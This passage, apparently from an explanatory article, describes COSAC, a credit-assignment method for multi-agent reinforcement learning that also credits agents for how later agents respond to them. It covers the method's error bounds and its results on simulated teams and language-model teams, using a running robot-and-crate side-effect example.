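| B agrees to the request | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B refuses | 0 | 8 | −8 |

Asking raises A's penalty by 8, the harm it causes on average, and agreeing raises B's by 10. Under the ordinary aristocrat utility, A's penalty would always be zero.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that their signal is factored when all other agents' actions are fixed. It remains correct when later agents respond, because the reference term uses only earlier actions, which the agent can't affect. Among reference terms that use only earlier actions, theirs gives the smallest expected square for the averaged signal. The proof uses the same identity that makes the average outcome the best reference term when agents act simultaneously.

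However, including responses makes the signal harder to learn from, because a reference term that doesn't depend on the later agents' choices can't cancel the noise those choices create. The first agent acts before all the others, so its reference term is a constant and removes no noise. When A asks, its penalty in a single run is 6 if B agrees and −4 if B refuses. A can learn the effect of asking only from the average over many responses, which is 4.

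### How COSAC estimates it

COSAC, the training method that Deshmukh and colleagues built on this signal, gets that average without measuring more outcomes. It has three steps:

1. Run the whole team several times and record one team reward for each run.
2. Fit a model that predicts the reward as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action.
3. For each agent in turn, run the later agents' policies again from the same earlier actions, both with the action the agent took and with alternatives. Score these imagined runs with the fitted model, then update the agent.

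Because COSAC updates the agents in the order they act, the later agents haven't yet changed when it estimates how they would respond.

When each agent has a separate term, its credit splits into two parts. The direct part is the difference between the agent's own term and its average. The induced part is the change in later agents' terms caused by their responses to the agent's action. When A asks B to take the crate, the direct part of A's penalty is 0 and the induced part is 4.

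Two bounds describe the errors. The bias in an agent's credit is at most

(average change in the model's error when the agent changes its action) + (largest model error) × (largest change in later agents' behaviour).

The last factor sums the changes in the probabilities of the later agents' actions. If they don't react, only the first term remains. In the crate example, A's request raises the probability that B crosses from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the probability that B doesn't cross from 1 to 0.2, a total change of 1.6. If the model can be off by as much as 5, the second term alone allows a bias of 8, as large as the effect of asking. The guarantee therefore weakens as reactions get stronger, although the actual bias may be much smaller than the bound.

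The bound on variance also has two parts. One comes from noise in the measured rewards and grows in proportion to one plus the number of later agents. The other comes from the imagined runs, and it grows with the square of the number of later agents and shrinks in proportion to the number of imagined runs. With 15 later agents instead of one, and everything else equal, the first part is 8 times as large and the second is 225 times as large. Imagined runs need no new measurements of reward, so a designer can more easily add them. The published algorithm reuses some of its samples, which the bound doesn't fully cover.

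The method assumes that each agent makes one decision, in a known order. Deshmukh and colleagues leave tasks with several rounds of decisions to later work. Free text also has to be sorted into a limited number of action types before the model can use it.

### COSAC's results

Deshmukh and colleagues first used simulated teams in which they could compute the exact credit. With 16 agents, COSAC's mean squared error was about 30 times lower than that of MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the shared reward, and about half that of C3, which replays later agents' actions and requires new reward measurements. Better credit mattered less in small teams. With two agents, MA-GRPO learned slightly better than COSAC, but with ten, COSAC's regret (its shortfall from the best reward) was 18% lower than MA-GRPO's.

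They also removed the induced part of the credit. When later agents did not systematically follow earlier ones, the direct part alone did as well as full COSAC or slightly better. As the tendency to follow grew stronger, full COSAC did better. This result is the most relevant to the crate problem because it shows that penalizing an agent for others' responses helps when those responses are substantial.

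COSAC's performance depends on how well its model describes interactions between agents. In a two-agent game where the reward depended only on the combination of actions, using a separate term for each agent gave a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 from using the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced regret to 0.084. But when the agents' effects were separate, the extra terms raised regret from 0.160 to 0.183.

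Pairwise terms aren't a safe default for side effects either. If a designer fits them to all eight joint plans in the corridor, the estimated marginal harm of entering is 10, 14 or 18, but the true values are 0, 24 and 8. Robots that choose at the same time and adjust to these penalties settle with two in the corridor, for a total cost of 39, compared with 32 under the cruder additive model. A term for all three robots would make the model exact, but the number of such terms grows very quickly with team size.

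The two language-model tests measured training regret, which is one minus the average reward during training, so a lower figure means faster learning. In the first, four small models answered science questions in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. COSAC's training regret was 17% lower than MA-GRPO's, the best of the three alternatives. When the reward was for individual correct answers, COSAC still learned slightly faster on average, but MA-GRPO ended with a higher reward, 0.922 compared with 0.903.

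In the second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer wrote short programs. Training regret was 61% lower than with MA-GRPO, the only alternative tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and one of the ten tasks produced 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

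All of these tests used team reward, and none measured side effects. Serious harm might never appear in a training session as short as the programming teams' 360 runs per task. COSAC also has to run the later agents' policies to find out how they would respond. It can do this for a team of models that the designer owns, but the designer would first have to model the behaviour of the gardener or another firm's robot.
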